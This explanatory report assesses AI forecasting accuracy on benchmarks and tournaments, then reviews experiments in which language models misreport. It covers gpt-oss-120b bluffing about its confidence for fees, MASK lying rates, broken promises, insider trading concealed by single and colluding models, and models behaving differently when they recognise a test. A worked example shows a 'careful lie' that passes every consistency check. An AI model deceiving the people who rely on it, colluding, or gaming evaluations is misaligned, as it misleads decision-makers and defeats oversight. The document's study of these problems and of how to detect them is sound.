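The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports a p-value of 0.41 for the accuracy gap between Cassi's system and superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. "Parity" here means that the data don't clearly show a difference in accuracy, which is weaker than showing that the two are equal.

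But AI systems have improved quickly. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters still led the best model, GPT-4.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the lead at 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, and extrapolated that it would disappear around November 2026.

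Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although their method normally includes discussion and updating. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that AI developers can make many attempts. The best of several hundred entries will rank first partly through luck, as with the optimiser's curse. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the old human baseline is becoming less reliable, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

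### The Metaculus Cup and FutureEval

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs competitions in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time, so their scores can be compared without adjusting for difficulty. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. Entrants earn more points the longer their forecasts stay close to the right answer, which suits a program that can check the news at any hour. One man in Texas built the winning AI in less than 150 hours for a few thousand dollars.

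A single Cup has only about fifty questions (Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*) and hundreds of people enter, so luck affects who finishes first. The human entrants also aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, although he works with an AI forecasting company and thinks AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters.

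FutureEval, a stricter test also run by Metaculus, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten bots. In spring 2026 the two teams answered 99 shared questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The organisers chose the bots by their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't earn a place on the team through luck on the shared questions. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

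The head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the human professionals gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals gave it 70% and the bots 60%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the average score for each season. The last column shows the probability that would give the bots that average score on an outcome the professionals put at 70%.

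| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, had already described the spring result as close. The summer gap of 0.26 points has a p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in more than nine seasons out of ten.

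A real difference is still possible. A gap of 0.26 with that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the professionals' true lead could plausibly be as large as 6.6 points, or the bots' as large as 6. A 6.6-point lead would be like the bots giving 66% to outcomes that the professionals give 70%.

The result also applies only to the best bots. When Wilson combined all 274 bots into one team, the team scored −12.08, about as badly as the selected team did in 2024. In the summer ranking of individuals, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. A city that buys an AI forecaster can't assume it will perform like the winners unless that product has its own track record.

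### AI forecasts and market prices

Some of the accuracy these competitions measure comes from other people's forecasts. ForecastBench's market questions include the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and the superforecasters had these prices too. Dominus calculates that copying the price would score about 70.9 on these questions. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than that.

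He also tested 527 entries against the market price on the due date, which is harder to beat because it is more recent. The market did significantly better than 442 of them. After correcting for the number of tests, he found none that did significantly better than the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

The Institute runs its own basic models with and without the market price. Their median market score is 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is barely better than always saying 50%. Specialised systems probably lose less without the price because they can search for information themselves. But the council's AI would have no price to consult, because there would be no market in road deaths after a handover.

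*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that combines several AI agents, each of which does its own research. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, the system was slightly less accurate than the market. The average of its forecasts and the market's was more accurate than the market alone, so its forecasts contained information that the market price didn't reflect.

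*FORECASTGYM* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) hid the market price from the models it tested, and all of them did worse than the market. It also left out questions with a price below 10% or above 90%. On the remaining questions, the market's initial prices had a Brier score of 0.215, which would be only 53.6 on ForecastBench's scale. Markets score about 72 on ForecastBench itself, where half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%. A forecaster's score therefore depends heavily on how many easy questions the test includes.

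In a *Financial Times* test described by Good Judgment, an AI system was as accurate as the market at predicting the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. According to the explanation it generated for one forecast, the system had relied heavily on trackers of market prices. A council that uses such a system to check a market forecast may therefore not get an independent second opinion.

Some AI developers make money by betting against markets. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gained 6% between June and September 2026 on a portfolio that began at $100,000, and that one of the developers behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94m in seven months. His return was the sixth-best in the history of the market he used. The most successful of many traders will usually have been lucky as well as skilled, so his result is weak evidence of what a typical AI forecaster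 would earn.

### Answers that leak into tests on past events

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so developers often test a forecaster on past events. They tell it to forecast as if the date were earlier and restrict what it can read. The test measures forecasting only if the outcome hasn't reached the system some other way.

A model tested on past events may have learned the outcomes in training. A tester could choose events from after its training data ends, but a newer model will need newer questions. She could also tell the model to ignore what it knows about later events, an approach called simulated ignorance. But the instruction doesn't delete the knowledge, so she can't be sure whether a good forecast came from reasoning or memory.

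Searching the web creates another leak. A search engine can restrict results to pages dated before the cutoff, but a sports site may replace its match preview with the final score and keep the original date. The search engine may also rank old pages using information from after the cutoff. Tao and colleagues measured the problem by recording search results for 150 questions before the outcomes were known and repeating the searches afterwards. Despite the date filters, the later searches returned pages that practically revealed the answer for up to 92% of the questions.

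Even a much smaller leak can distort a comparison. Suppose a forecaster would have a Brier score of 0.2 without the leak, and the leak gives it the answers to 30% of the questions. Its Brier score improves to 0.14, which raises its ForecastBench score from about 55 to 63, a bigger gain than the difference between ordinary people's scores and superforecasters' scores.

Alur and colleagues claimed in 2025 that their system had matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench's past questions. They cited 2025 work by Paleka and others on how hard it is to enforce a cutoff date, and built a separate check for leaked information. The system was also competitive with market prices on markets that were still open, but this sample was small.

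Tao and colleagues avoid the search problem by saving the results while a question is open and giving the same saved pages to every model later. This also lets them separate a model's reasoning from its research. Changing the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. Where models did much worse than the market, missing public information explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading it. The council may find it as useful to ask which records the system searched as which model it uses.

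But the pages must have been saved before the event, so nobody can build such a test today for a decision made in 2010. Forecasts of open questions also avoid the leak, but the tester has to wait for the answers. This is partly why the most reliable tests cover such short periods.

### Conditional and causal questions

The council's question is conditional: it asks what will happen if the city hands over its signals. Most tournament questions have no such condition. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that in the Institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models seemed partly to misunderstand what a condition was. The staff expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new benchmark. They believed AIs were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but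 weren't willing to guess how AIs compared with an average intelligent person.

Conditional forecasts are also slower to test, because a tester can score only those whose condition comes true. Getting 100 scored forecasts about actions that decision-makers take one time in five requires about 500 questions. The actions they take may also differ from the ones they reject, so the scored forecasts may not be representative of the rest.

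Causal forecasts are harder still to test in the real world, which is why the Institute replays saved games of Freeciv. Suppose an AI must forecast whether a player will lose a city, and whether a wall would help. Players mostly build walls when an enemy army is approaching. The researchers let the saved game run many times without interfering, then run it again with the wall always built and again with it never built. The results might look like this:

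| What the AI must forecast | How researchers find the answer | Chance of losing the city |
|---|---|---|
| Will the player lose the city? | Count losses in all the undisturbed games | 28% |
| Will she lose it if she builds a wall? | Count losses in undisturbed games with a wall | 43% |
| Will she lose it if she doesn't? | Count losses in undisturbed games without a wall | 19% |
| What if the researchers add a wall? | Force the wall in every game | 23% |
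| What if they prevent one? | Forbid the wall in every game | 38% |

The conditional figures make the wall look harmful because cities with walls are usually the ones under threat. In the forced games, the wall reduces the risk by 15 points. If an AI answers the causal question with 43% and 19%, the researchers know it has confused the two kinds of forecast.

Forecasting the real world is harder than forecasting a game, but Astral Codex Ten argues that accuracy may drop by a similar amount in both as questions go from ordinary to conditional to causal. That is a reasonable starting assumption, though a game has fixed rules and records everything that happens in it. An AI could learn which facts to adjust for in the game Freeciv and still miss a relevant fact about a real road junction because nobody recorded it.

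### Forecasts over several years

The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. People's accuracy falls as the period gets longer. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen about as well as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an advantage over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly.

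Evidence about people is only a rough guide to the accuracy of AI forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. On 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The comparison covers only three years and doesn't directly measure AI accuracy. Astral Codex Ten mentions a study of 25-year forecasts, but that was also about people.

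An ideal experiment would ask an AI with no knowledge of recent history to forecast what came next. Developers could try this by training a model only on old text, but they would have to make sure the text contained no later edits or commentary. A model trained on less text might also forecast worse for reasons unrelated to how far ahead it was forecasting. For now, the council has almost no direct evidence on whether to trust an AI's five-year forecast of road deaths more than a statistician's.

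### Errors that point the same way

Random errors tend to cancel out over many questions, but some AI errors are systematic. Alur and colleagues found that language models move their forecasts too far towards 50%. When an event has an 85% chance, a model may report 60%. Pushing every forecast away from 50% by an amount estimated from past results corrects this. For example, squaring the odds turns 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, into odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%. The correction only helps if the model moves its forecast towards 50% as much on the new question as it did on the old ones.

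According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. The post describes this forecast as another failure.

Some experts reply that these misses may amount to a single mistake. Suppose forecasters give 5% to each of twenty AI achievements, and ten of them happen. If the forecasts were right and the achievements were independent, this would be almost impossible. But if all the achievements depended on whether AI progress sped up, one unlikely event could have affected every question. Others blame the usual forecasting method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past and adjusts only slightly. This works badly when change is accelerating.

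Asking an AI to assume faster progress doesn't solve the problem. Staff at the Institute said it then raises its estimates for every AI question without working out what faster progress would lead to. A city that asks how well AI traffic control will work in ten years may have the same problem.

Another systematic error is giving too much weight to what public figures say. FutureSearch's *AI takes people at their word* describes forecasts by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, using only research material from October 2025. Lebanon's parliament speaker had just declared that an American-led initiative for talks with Israel had collapsed. The model gave a 3% chance that the two countries would announce direct negotiations by the end of the year, although it had cited an article about American efforts to bring about such talks. The countries announced negotiations in December, which gave the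 forecast a Brier score of about 0.94, where 1 is the worst possible.

In a second case, President Trump had broken off contact with Venezuela. The model gave a 10% chance that either government would confirm direct contact by the end of the year, but Trump called President Maduro in November. In a third, a Nigerian lecturers' union held a press conference where it threatened a total strike with "no going back", but also said it would meet later to decide when to begin. The model gave a full national strike a 72% chance, but the union settled.

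Events with a 3% chance sometimes happen, so a single miss proves little. FutureSearch also sells forecasts and chose these examples from its own benchmark to illustrate a weakness. But expert reviewers found that failing to see public positions as bargaining tactics was one of the main strategic errors in the benchmark, and in two of the cases the model had found the contrary evidence but given it too little weight. FutureSearch doesn't know whether the same thing happens in ordinary conversations.

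An honest AI could pass on someone else's deception if it takes their claims at face value. Suppose the company that makes the city's signal controllers falsely announces that every junction will be ready by March. An AI that believes the announcement will forecast too few crashes, even if it has no stake in the vote.

### What a tournament score is worth to the council

These results are good evidence that the best AI systems can research a question about the next few months and give a sensible probability. AI forecasts are also cheaper and faster than those of expert humans. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

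The council still can't read the system's reliability directly from the leaderboard. A calibrated forecaster who was right 89% of the time would get a ForecastBench score of 68.8. She would be about as reliable as the honest adviser in the earlier example whose yes raised the council's confidence from 50% to 90%. On the harder questions that Tao and colleagues selected, the market's Brier score of 0.215 corresponds to being right only about 69% of the time. If the council's question is that hard, a yes from a completely honest adviser with the same 69% accuracy would raise its confidence from 50% to 69%, which is too low for a handover if the council requires 75%.

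None of these results measure honesty. A bot doesn't gain control of anything by correctly predicting Tesla's deliveries, and a strategic forecaster that wanted the city's trust would try as hard to win the Metaculus Cup as an honest one would. Excellent results in all three competitions would therefore barely change the chance that a bot would automatically answer yes when asked about the handover.

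A tournament could provide a limited test of honesty if it included questions whose outcomes mattered to the forecaster. FutureEval's spring questions included whether the US government would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk by May 2026, and several of the bots used Anthropic's models. If a model were consistently too optimistic about its own developer, and rival models with the same information were not, that would suggest bias. But a bot's tournament answer has almost no effect on what happens to the company, so a model that answered such questions honestly might still misreport when its answer could change a decision.

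## Experiments in which models had a reason to misreport

A forecasting tournament gives an AI system no reason to misreport, but experimenters can create such a reason and see how far the system's report then departs from the truth. Their results help the council estimate the chance of an automatic yes.

### An AI that earns a fee when the user delegates

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti study a user who faces one task in each of two rounds. In their main example, a completed task is worth 1 to her. She can do it herself, which always works but takes 0.5 in effort, or pay an AI 0.1 to try. The AI has an 85% chance of success on an easy task and 15% on a hard one, and only the AI can tell them apart. Delegating an easy task is therefore worth 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75, delegating a hard one is worth 0.05, and doing either herself is worth 0.5.

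The AI reports high or low confidence and keeps the fee even if it fails. Some AIs always report truthfully, while strategic ones report whatever earns them the most in fees. AIs also differ in ability, with 80% of tasks being easy for an able AI and 20% for a less able one. The user doesn't know which kind of AI she has, and she sees whether it succeeds only if she delegates the task.

Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in this game, because a strategic AI would gain by misreporting if the user expected honesty. Suppose the user starts with 50% belief in the AI's honesty and 50% in its ability, and expects a truthful first report. If the AI claims high confidence on a hard task and fails, she attributes the failure to bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail. Her belief in its honesty stays at 50%, and her belief in its ability rises to 80% because she takes the report as proof that the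 task was easy. If the AI admits that the task is hard, it earns nothing in this round. Her belief in its ability also drops to 20%, so it loses the next fee. Bluffing is therefore better for the AI in both rounds.

Bluffing becomes risky once the user expects it. If every strategic AI bluffed on every hard task, one failure would cut the user's belief in the AI's honesty from 50% to 13%, and she wouldn't delegate again. The AI would have to weigh the current fee against an 85% chance of losing the next one. It would still bluff every time if the first round had more than 46% of the weight in its total payoff. An AI that put less weight on the first round would bluff on about 65% of hard tasks. If strategic AIs bluffed less than that, the user would see admitting that a task was hard more as a sign of low ability than of honesty, and they would again lose the next fee by admitting it.

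A strategic AI bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is, when the user trusts it enough to forgive a failure. Arghal and colleagues also find equilibria in which the AI sometimes understates its confidence, but only if the user thinks that fewer than half of AIs are honest.

### What a language model did in the game

Arghal and colleagues then put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in the AI's place. The prompt gave the model its true chance of success, the payoffs and the user's current beliefs. It also described the model as strategic and capable, and told it to maximise its total payoff. Because the prompt stated the true chance, a false report couldn't come from misjudging the task.

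Across 3,999 valid answers, the model claimed high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. It bluffed less than a perfect strategist would, doing so 72% of the time in cases where the equilibrium was to bluff every time. The prompt also required it to state the payoff it expected from each report, and when the expected payoffs differed, it chose the report with the higher one 95% of the time. Its mistake was to underestimate how likely the user was to delegate, which it put at 68% on average in cases where she was certain to do so.

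A user who believed these reports would lose 68% of what she would have gained from an honest AI, averaged over the starting beliefs in the experiment. She gains 0.25 by delegating an easy task instead of doing it herself and loses 0.45 when she believes a bluff, so one bluff cancels the gains from nearly two good delegations.

A wary user could recover only 29% of that loss, or about 20 of the 68 points, even if she knew exactly how common strategic AIs are and how often they bluff. For example, suppose that half of all tasks are easy, half of AIs are honest, and the rest always claim high confidence. With only honest AIs, she would gain 0.125 per task on average. The bluffs reduce this to 0.0125 even if she knows about them, because she can't tell which high reports are bluffs and can only accept or refuse them all. A user who knows about the bluffing but underestimates how capable the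 AIs are may even do worse than a trusting one, because she refuses too many good offers.

The 68% figure rests partly on assumptions. The experiment measured only the first round, and Arghal and colleagues assume that a strategic AI always bluffs in the second, where about two-thirds of the loss occurs. They also apply an able AI's bluffing rate to less able ones, which bluffed 11 percentage points less often in a smaller test. The bluffing rate also depends on the prompt's wording, and ranged from 56% to 86% across five versions. The main results come from the version with the least bluffing. With the most manipulative reports, the trusting user's loss was 85%.

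### Confidence on real maths questions

On a real task, nobody can tell the model its exact chance of success, so Arghal and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b multiple-choice maths questions twice, once plainly and once inside the game, and compared 1,088 pairs of answers.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 72.6% | 66.5% |
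| Extra confidence when right compared with when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Correct answers among those with at least 90% confidence | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model's overconfidence rose from about 10 points to 19, and its reports became much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. But more of the rise in overconfidence came from lower accuracy than from higher reported confidence, and the researchers couldn't establish why accuracy fell. A more direct sign of misreporting is that, when the model's confidence was below 60% when asked plainly, it reported 60% or more in the game 65% of the time. Some of those figures might also have risen if the model had been asked plainly again, since selecting unusually low answers makes a rise more likely.

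### Statements that contradict a model's own answers

The maths test treats a model's plain answer as its belief and checks whether the answer changes when there is something to gain. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, make a similar comparison in about 1,500 cases. Each concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two related questions if the answer is yes or no. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. They then give the model a task in which a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press release or a grant proposal. If what the model writes clearly contradicts its belief, they count it as a lie.

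This separates honesty from accuracy. A model that sincerely gives the wrong poverty rate both times is inaccurate but honest. Refusals and evasions don't count as lies. Neither do omissions, so the city's "fewer deaths in 92% of futures" would not count as a lie either.

Ten leading models of the time lied in between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (correlation −0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the individual scores are out of date. The split between accuracy and honesty matters more to the council, which can't assume that a better forecaster is also more truthful.

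Deciding what a model believes is the weak point of the method. As a check, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether its earlier statement had been true. Its answers agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases.

### Promises, hidden roles and insider trading

In the Diner's Dilemma, friends split a restaurant bill equally, so someone who has promised to order a cheap meal can gain by ordering an expensive one. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on this game and five similar ones. The models saw what every player had announced and then chose an action in private. In 56.6% of scenarios on average, they did not take the action they had announced.

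Many of these departures helped the model at the group's expense, but some hurt nobody. In a game that needs one volunteer, for example, a player can drop out without harming the group if two others have already offered. Most of the models usually showed no sign in their reasoning that they recognized they were breaking a promise. The researchers assigned the announcements rather than letting the models choose them. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own, but a model might equally treat words it didn't choose as less binding.

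DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, used a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing side. They gave each model an invented record of the earlier rounds, assigned it the secret role, and had the other players demand to know which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once. This doesn't show that every model lies often, because the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. A model with a 10% chance of lying in each trial would have a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials.

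An older experiment is closer to the council's situation because the model reports to someone who relies on it. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues built a simulation in which a model manages a company's investments and receives a tip about an unannounced merger. It decides whether to trade, then explains its decision to a manager. According to DeLeeuw and colleagues, GPT-4 traded on the tip and concealed it.

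In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the simulation with seven open-weight models. They varied the instructions from ethical to ruthless and changed the pressure on the model, for example by putting the company's survival at risk. No prompt told the model to use the tip or hide it. A model working alone traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. In 31.0% of runs, or nearly nine in ten of those with a trade, it also gave a false reason and kept to it when the manager asked directly. When three models divided the work, these figures rose to 68.2% and 62.2% of runs. Agents working together therefore don't necessarily check one another.

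Training can reduce the problem. When Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty unrelated to trading, the teams' rate of sustained deception fell from 62% to 30%. Ethical instructions alone did little when a team's company was in danger, leaving the rate at 80%. Among those teams, a second method, in which smaller, honesty-trained models guided the training, cut the rate to 3%.

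### Models that recognise a test

All of this evidence is less useful if models behave differently when they recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which was which. If given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76–89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, newer models did better than older ones.

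Some models also say, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said so 20% of the time early in training and 80% by the end. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

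The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being in a test, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a difference of more than one percentage point in compliance with requests depending on whether they seemed to be under observation. It also cites a finding that awareness expressed in words had little effect on behaviour.

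If models do behave differently when they recognise a test, the results can be heavily distorted. Suppose a system misreports in half of the real cases where this would benefit it, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured misreporting rate will be only 10%. The error can also go the other way. A model may behave worse in a simulation because it recognises that nothing real is at stake, so a high rate of lying in an invented company may overestimate the rate in a real one.

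### Instructions and role-play

Critics can object that these experiments put the motive into the prompt. The gpt-oss-120b prompt described the model as strategic, explained that a strategic agent's report need not be true, and told it to maximise its payoff. A truthful report on a hard task could then count as a failure to follow instructions. Some MASK cases have the same weakness. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that one of the benchmark's six kinds of prompt gives the model the facts privately and encourages it to tell the user something else.

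This is a good reason not to read the 56% as a natural tendency. But a company that sells an AI adviser might also instruct it to increase sales, and the customer would never see that prompt. Models also misreport without such instructions. The insider-trading models were not told to deceive, and El and Zou's sales models misrepresented products slightly more often after training, despite instructions to be truthful.

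A related objection is that the models are playing a role. Lying is part of the party game, and doing it well doesn't show that a person would lie to her employer. A model trained on human writing may likewise continue the insider-trading story the way such stories usually go. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this by leaving out obvious fiction and role-play, and GPT-4o's later admissions suggest that it could still distinguish what it had said from the facts. They don't rule out role-play, since an actor can also say afterwards which lines were false.

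For the council, a false report does the same damage whether it comes from a role or from a lasting goal, but the cause matters for predicting when the system will misreport and how to stop it. If the cause is a role, a different prompt might remove it, but that isn't guaranteed. When Ren and colleagues told two older Llama models to be honest, the models' honesty scores rose by only 12 and 9 points. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi and colleagues call deception strategic only if there is evidence that the system treated the false belief as a way to achieve its objective. The confidence experiment comes closest to meeting this definition, because the model's reports followed the payoffs it had written down, but its objective came from the prompt. The broken promises mostly don't meet it, because the models rarely mentioned that they were deceiving anyone.

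### From the laboratory to the council's question

These experiments show that many models can give a false report when they have a reason to, even if they have the correct information. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose situations that would produce lies and didn't measure how common such situations are. If one conversation in a thousand put a model under the kind of pressure that MASK creates, and the model lied in 45% of those, such lies would appear in fewer than one conversation in 2,000.

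But the council is asking a system about a decision that would benefit that system, and the council can't check the answer until it has agreed. The laboratory rates are a better guide to this case than an average over all conversations, although they come from other models and tasks.

In the confidence experiment, a high report was 0.98/0.56, or about 1.8, times as likely on an easy task as on a hard one. If the council started at 50% and heard a yes with that likelihood ratio, it should end up about 64% confident, or only about 54% with the ratio from the prompt that produced the most bluffing. Both are below the 75% it needs for a handover. A low report remained strong evidence that a task was hard, because the model almost never gave one on an easy task.

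The council could run a similar comparison on its own system by asking for the same crash forecast many times, describing it sometimes as a routine estimate and sometimes as the basis for a handover. But matching forecasts would prove little, because a system that recognised the comparison could keep its answers the same.

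## Experiments on detecting false claims from an AI's own output

The council can also look for signs of a false report in what the system produces, without learning anything new about road safety. It can compare the system's answers with one another, question several copies of it, read the reasoning it writes before answering, or measure activity inside the model. Researchers have tried all of these methods on models whose lies they already knew about, and had more success with some models than with others.

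### Answers that break the rules of probability

A consistency check tests whether a forecaster's answers to related questions obey the rules of probability. It doesn't require waiting for outcomes, so the council could run one today on a forecast for 2031.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a bank will fail this year and a 60% chance that it won't. If she means both figures, she should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bank fails, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it survives. Someone who sells her both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whichever happens, so she is sure to lose 20 cents. If her figures added up to less than 100%, the other person could make a sure profit by buying the tickets from her instead.

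In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a measure on this idea. It is the gain, under a logarithmic score, that an opponent can guarantee by replacing the forecasts with consistent ones. For the bank, the best replacement is 50% for each outcome. If the bank fails, the opponent gains ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.04, and the gain is the same if it survives. They used this measure instead of the 20 cents because the 20 cents treats very different mistakes as equal. Forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite add up to ten points away from 100%, and so do forecasts of 89% and 1%, but the 1% is a much worse error if the right answer is 11%. The measure is 0.01 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. Paleka and colleagues counted anything from 0.01 upwards as a violation.

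The researchers tested ten rules. One is that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, must equal the chance of both. For example, if a model gives a handover a 50% chance, and gives fewer than forty deaths a 76% chance if the handover happens, it must give a 38% chance to both happening. The researchers put the related questions to each model separately, so that it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. Another rule is that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, broke that rule in 58% of cases drawn from forecasting sites and 52% of those drawn from news articles.

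Models with larger violations also tended to be less accurate. Across all ten rules, the correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.62 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The rule about A and B had the strongest correlations, at 0.92 and 0.71. The rule for an event and its opposite had a correlation of 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where models that broke it more tended to be more accurate.

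These correlations arise partly because better models tend to do better across tasks. A model's error rate on a general-knowledge exam correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for consistency. The study also covered only a small group of models from 2024. Consistency could help the council choose between systems for long-range forecasts, but it is a rough guide to their accuracy.

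### Forcing forecasts to agree

A failed check shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give the example of a system that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve, but if they are 40% and 30%, the change makes the first forecast wrong when it had been correct.

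Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.1 search the web and forecast 1,587 ForecastBench questions, along with related questions generated by another model. They then trained a smaller model to read each group of forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revise the forecasts together. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and reduced inconsistencies by 82–90%. When the researchers instead told GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent, it removed every contradiction, but its Brier score got 4% worse.

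Most of the improvement in accuracy seems to have come from the reasoning. When the smaller model couldn't see it, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. When the researchers kept the reasoning but stopped penalising inconsistency, the score improved by 9.7%, as much as with the penalty. Paleka and colleagues also found that adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy one rule didn't reliably make them more accurate, or more consistent with other rules.

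### A lie that passes every check

Suppose the city's system estimates that the council is equally likely to accept or refuse the handover, for reasons unrelated to road safety. It puts the chance of fewer than forty deaths at 60% with a handover and 55% without one. To convince the council that the chance with a handover is 80%, it can change only that figure or also change every figure that depends on it.

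| Question | Honest answer | Careless lie | Careful lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than forty deaths, given a handover | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Fewer than forty deaths, given no handover | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Fewer than forty deaths | 57.5% | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| Forty deaths or more | 42.5% | 42.5% | 32.5% |
| A handover and fewer than forty deaths | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The careless lie fails a check, because half of 80% is 40%, not 30%. The careful lie passes every check because its answers all come from a single set of probabilities, which describes an imaginary city where the new signals work better, so nobody can construct a sure loss from them.

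Passing the checks is therefore only weak evidence of honesty. Failing them is also weak evidence of lying, since o1-mini failed one of them more than half the time when it had nothing to gain by lying. Asking more questions makes a false account harder to maintain, but mainly when the questioner can check some of the answers independently.

### Questioning copies of the system

Police question suspects separately because people who invent a story rarely invent the same details. The council could similarly put its question to ten copies of the system that can't communicate with one another. But the copies have the same training and may have the same stake in the answer, so they could all give the same false answer.

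Honest copies also disagree by chance. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1 on each question, the squared error in its forecasts for an event and its opposite fell by 76%, which suggests that most of that inconsistency was noise. Averaging reduces such noise, but it can't remove a bias that all the copies share. In the earlier example with an even chance of an automatic yes, a unanimous yes from a thousand copies with the same motive would raise the council's confidence only to 67%.

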